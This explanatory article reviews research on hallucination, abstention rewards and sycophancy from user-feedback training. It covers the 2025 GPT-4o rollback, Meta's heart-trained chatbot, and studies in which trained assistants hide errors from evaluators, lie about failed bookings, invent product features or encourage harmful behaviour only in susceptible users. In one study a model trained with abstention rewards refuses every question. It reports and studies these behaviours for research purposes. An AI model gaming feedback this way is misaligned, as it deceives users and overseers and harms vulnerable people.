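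Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, the method cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the method improved the scores of all four models they tested, whatever the penalty. When the penalty was zero, the models used the two answers to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

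### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

A developer can also put the penalty into the training reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), using GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four ordinary options and a fifth, "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention a value $r$ that the researchers varied.

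Answering then scores $2c-1$ on average, so it is better than abstaining when $c>(1+r)/2$. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues that lets a user choose the threshold $t$, then sets $r=2t-1$ from the same relation. The table adds the threshold to Jha and colleagues' results.

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
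| Granite | No training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| | +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | No training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| | +0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

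At $r=-0.5$, guessing at random among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, and both models stopped abstaining. Both abstained more as $r$ rose, but the test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Compared with the untrained Qwen model, only the largest reward clearly reduced wrong answers, by 17.0 points, and it also lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. On this comparison, Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate rewards consistently reduce wrong answers does not hold for Qwen.

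Granite refused to answer anything at $r=+0.3$, as one would expect from a model that cannot tell which questions it knows. It was right less than half the time, and answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 65%. A model with the same confidence on every question would therefore do best to abstain on all of them. Qwen was right about 65% of the time, close to the threshold, and kept answering more than half of the questions.

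Once a model abstains on almost every question, GRPO has difficulty reversing this, because most groups contain only abstentions and produce no update. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses such collapses and presents them as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. Its remedy resembles a method by Damani and colleagues in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $s$, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which is based on the squared error of that confidence. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error. The model then does best by reporting the probability $c$ that its answer is correct, which earns $c^2$ on average. Its reward rises when it reports its confidence accurately and when it is right more often, so it has no incentive to stop answering.

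Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended maths questions. It almost never abstained before training, so GRPO had no abstentions to reinforce, and with $r=-0.25$ it still never abstained. It answered 66% of questions correctly and 34% wrongly. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain before GRPO by training it on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After GRPO with $r=-0.5$, it answered 35% of the maths questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Compared with the first run, wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and correct answers by 31.

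### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues assert that benchmark scores influence developers' choices of data and algorithms, but they do not test this. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one remedy, but not that any developer rejected it for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, despite its lower accuracy on this test.

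The claim is easier to defend for RLVR, where the score is the training reward and so affects the model directly rather than through a leaderboard. Jha and colleagues' models stopped abstaining at $r=-0.5$, and treating an abstention as a wrong answer is the same as setting $r=-1$ on their scale, which discourages abstention further. It is less clear whether a model that learns to guess on maths problems will also guess about birthdays. Other parts of post-training could also encourage guessing, if users prefer confident replies or a verifier accepts some wrong answers.

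A penalty also helps only if the model can partly predict when it is likely to be wrong. GPT-5-mini evidently can. In the ordinary SimpleQA run, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so it was right on roughly 9% of the ones it would have skipped. It was still too confident for a strict test, since with a penalty of 1 it would have scored better by never answering. In the open-rubric experiment, all four larger models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, unless they used the consistency check.

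Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap inside ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more strongly each model favoured starting an answer than starting a phrase such as "I don't know". This difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the models' internal activity decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often, so the models contained information that they did not fully use. Most of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, which may be easier for a model to detect than a gap in its own memory.

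Grading can explain why a model guesses instead of abstaining, but not why it doesn't know the answer. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list grading as one of four sources of hallucination, along with limits on what any program can compute, gaps and errors in the data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They also claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but their main proof counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that a model can avoid false statements by abstaining.

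None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes, and changing the penalty would not address every cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text as tokens instead of single letters, which makes counting letters difficult, and a model that is confident in a wrong count will give that answer whatever the penalty. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word one letter at a time and found the single D.

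## ChatGPT trained on users' approval in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### The update and its withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT had offered since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy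 in GPT‑4o*, from the same week, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

A small example shows how an added signal can weaken an old one. Suppose the old signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering reply wins when

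$$0.4\,w>0.2\,(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is above one third. At a weight of one quarter, the frank reply still wins. But if another change in the same update halves the old signal's preference for frankness, the threshold drops to one fifth and the flattering reply wins. Two changes that each look harmless can therefore cause sycophancy together.

OpenAI gives an explanation of this kind but calls it an "early assessment". It says each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its shorter account, OpenAI says less cautiously that it "focused too much on short-term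 feedback". Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The company is more definite about what its checks had found before the release.

- Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, suggested that the small number of people who tried the new model liked it.
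- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies, and usage. Users who approve of flattery during training will also approve of it in the test, so the test had the same bias as the training data, as does a held-out set of accepted loan applicants. The experts' impressions were the only evidence that depended on neither users' approval nor a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results are good.

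### Who gives ratings

Most replies get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. The users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If those turns were a random sample, the low rate would matter little, because if 80% of the ratings were positive, the standard error of that figure would be under three percentage points.

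But people choose when to rate, and that choice often depends on the reply. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones rate the reply, the company receives nine thumbs up and five thumbs down. From these ratings alone, it would conclude that 64% of replies were satisfactory, when the true figure is 90%.

More ratings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The same 14 clicks could come from a chatbot that satisfies 64% of its users, if all users are equally likely to rate, or from one that satisfies half of them, if 1.8% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users rate. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) call such ratings missing not at random. They tested corrections on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of the truth. In their simulations,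 the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic was still wrong by 22 to 33 points, but its error fell to between 4 and 13 points when it started with some information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond.

All three chatbots above produce the same counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, so a company cannot use the counts alone to work out how willing each group is to rate. It would need outside evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen users, although Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can get this information from its own feedback.

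Surveys have their own bias, because people respond differently when asked for their opinion. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive comments on replies during a chat are rare and negative ones are common, particularly late in the conversation. By contrast, users in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) gave many perfect scores when an automated interviewer asked for a rating, but their answers to its other questions implied a much wider range of opinions, including many poor ones.

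Selection harms training most when users rate some kinds of reply more often than others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test of this at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, counting every reply without one as a negative example. A useful answer that a user read without reacting therefore counted against similar answers.

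They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the predicted hearts a different weight in each, and ran each version on at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, and when hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes said it in reply after reply to users who had not finished talking. Both versions that Meta trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

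Han and colleagues summarise the result as up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which fits the middle row of the table better than the last. The helpfulness score predicts what paid annotators would prefer, so it doesn't measure benefit directly. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means 28 more per 100,000 messages, and this doesn't show whether the other users were better off.

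### What users can tell when they rate

Even if everybody rated every reply, users would leave some errors unreported because they didn't notice them. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. A programmer who uses Cursor's Composer can run the code and see whether it fails, but someone who asks whether to leave a job or confront a relative may not learn for months whether the advice was good.

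Suppose 20,000 people ask a chatbot about their plans to start a business. Half get an enthusiastic reply whatever the plan, and half get a frank assessment. The enthusiastic reply helps the 3,000 people whose plans are sound and harms the other 7,000, who later lose money. The frank assessment helps 9,000. But 9,500 people are pleased with the enthusiastic reply when they get it, and only 6,000 are pleased with the frank one. Two percent of the pleased users click thumbs up, and four percent of the displeased users click thumbs down.

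| | Enthusiastic reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Helped in the end | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Pleased at the time | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs up | 190 | 120 |
| Thumbs down | 20 | 160 |
| Positive share of ratings | 90% | 43% |

Even if the reply harmed all 500 displeased users in the first column, the harmful replies would still get 130 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so 87% of their ratings would be positive. Training on these ratings would make the chatbot more enthusiastic.

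A company could remove the effects of low and uneven response by persuading everyone to rate. The positive shares would then be 95% and 60%, which narrows the gap but leaves the harmful reply ahead. The order reverses only if people rate after finding out what happened, when the shares would be 30% and 90%. The remaining error is in what the label measures, as when medical costs are used in place of illness. The corrections that Morandi and Viswanathan tested do not address this error, because they define a good reply as one a person would rate satisfactory.

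### Training on what an evaluator believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model learns when its evaluators see only part of what it did. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare pairs of attempts and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

Let $s$ be everything that happens in an attempt and $G(s)$ its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only $o$, perhaps a log file, and forms a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about how likely each possible course of events $s'$ is. The value that she believes the attempt achieved is

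$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s').$$

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator prefers one attempt to another with a probability that depends only on the difference between their believed values. Her choices therefore reveal $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and nothing more about $G$. It follows that, with unlimited data and a fixed relation between events and what she sees, the best policy according to RLHF is the one that maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The errors in her estimate are

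$$E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}),$$

where $E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error.

One of their examples concerns an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The values here are invented. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with the error hidden −4, because nobody knows to fix it. Half the installations fail. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did not attempt the installation, which would be worth 0. She therefore values a hidden failure at $0.2\times(-4)=-0.8$, which is 3.2 too high.

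| | True value of a failure | Believed value of a failure | True average | Believed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors hidden | −4 | −0.8 | 3 | 4.6 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors, although showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If the evaluator is suspicious enough to think a hidden failure is more than 50% likely, hiding errors looks worse to her than showing them, so it is no longer rewarded.

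Training can also go wrong when the evaluator underestimates the assistant's work. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 10, but the software prints nothing when it works. The evaluator sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the assistant installed anything, so she values the attempt at 4. The assistant could instead print a long report that proves its success but wastes her time, which reduces the value to 7. Training favours the report because she rates it higher, even though it is actually worth 3 less than the silent installation. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. More trust would not solve the problem, because an evaluator who assumes that an empty log means success will be just as happy with an assistant that installs nothing.

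They prove that when RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the evaluator, the learned policy must show at least one of these two faults. They also tried to correct for the evaluator's limited view by building her beliefs into the training. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulations, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The correction needs an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs, which a company with millions of users does not have. Even with an accurate account, it fails in some cases because her choices do not contain enough information to recover the true values.

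The analysis allows the evaluator's beliefs to be mistaken in any way, but it assumes that what she sees depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on the assistant's actions. So it doesn't cover an assistant that influences her by talking to her, as a flattering chatbot does.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied such an assistant in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about six months before the GPT-4o update. They had language models play the users, since training a chatbot to manipulate real people would be unethical. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe.

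In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated its replies positive or negative. The researchers then trained it with KTO, a method that needs only individual good and bad examples rather than pairs. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

- Users in a therapy chat wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see that it had.
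- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

When every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

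Not everybody in a therapy chat would realistically reward such replies, so the researchers made only some users susceptible and described them in the conversation as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

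Such a small group can have this effect because the chatbot can adapt its reply to what it reads about the user. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, with these rates reversed for everyone else. Giving everyone sound advice gets 88.8% approval. Encouraging everyone gets 31.2%, so the majority's ratings prevent the chatbot from learning to do that. Encouraging only the susceptible users gets 90%, which is just 1.2 points more than giving everyone sound advice, but it doesn't lower approval in either group.

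Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety-training data, which made up as much as 75% of the total but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The second was to have another language model check each conversation and remove those it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tested was clearly best. One version instead kept the harmful replies as negative examples, as Cursor did with broken tool calls.

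The filter sometimes led to a less obvious fault. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. In the therapy chats, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on borderline cases that passed.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data even improved some scores without making the therapy chats safer. The sycophancy test that OpenAI has promised to add may therefore miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. Language models that read the training conversations could recognise the obvious cases, but often not the subtle ones.

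The experiment depends on how realistic the simulated users are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users are unrealistic in one of the four settings, because those who take up a harmful habit have a good experience and so rate the chatbot more highly. The results show what training does if a few people reward harmful replies, but they don't show how many real people would do so.

### Ratings compared with other judgements

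Some experiments with real people measure both how much they like a reply and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. Eleven language models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

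The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in each experiment.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
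|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The first experiment is fairly good evidence that people give higher ratings to worse advice, if the forum's verdicts were sound. The second is weaker evidence, because nobody independently judged who was right, and some participants may have owed no apology.

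In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compared users' ratings of real conversations with what it calls disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers then applied the same method to more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

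Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

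People may be giving low ratings to harm they notice and high ratings when they miss it, which would produce this pattern. But the way the researchers found these cases probably explains some of it. They identified adopted beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would write, and harmful actions partly from expressions of regret. The higher ratings for disempowerment potential avoid this problem because the classifier did not need to find either kind of remark. However, each of these ratings covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who rate may also differ from those who do not.

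Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies evaluators would choose and supplies rewards in training. Theirs aimed at helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 invented prompts, they had Claude write 32 replies and let the preference model pick the best. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering replies were. A reward of this type would neither have produced nor counteracted the effect that raw thumbs-up data suggest.

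### Ratings given after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, such as a television's resolution, but the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, asked questions and decided whether to buy. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$500 when a suitable product was available for \$400 scored 0.8.

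Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase had turned out. A language model simulated both the customer and the outcome, a method they call hindsight simulation. Even an imperfect simulation can help, because an assistant can raise an immediate rating by making a customer too optimistic, but it cannot change the outcome of a given purchase by describing the product differently.

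The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then had 200 people use one assistant or the other and rate it both before and after they learned the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
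| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In an A/B test based on the first rating, the two assistants would have looked almost equally good. The difference appeared only once people knew what they had bought. The study covered just ten shopping situations, with requirements the researchers assigned, but the effect was large.

Shopping is also an easy case, because the buyer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution. Training had only a small effect on sycophancy outside shopping. On one test, the original model gave in to users' preferences 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

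After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice whose faults become obvious, but users can stay satisfied with a chatbot that harms them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and became less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of reply styles, most participants chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. A company that measured satisfaction or continued use over the three weeks could have counted the chatbot as a success.

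Later ratings can also bring back one-sided feedback. In the shopping study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing new. If an assistant talks a customer out of a purchase that would have suited her, she has no bad outcome to report.
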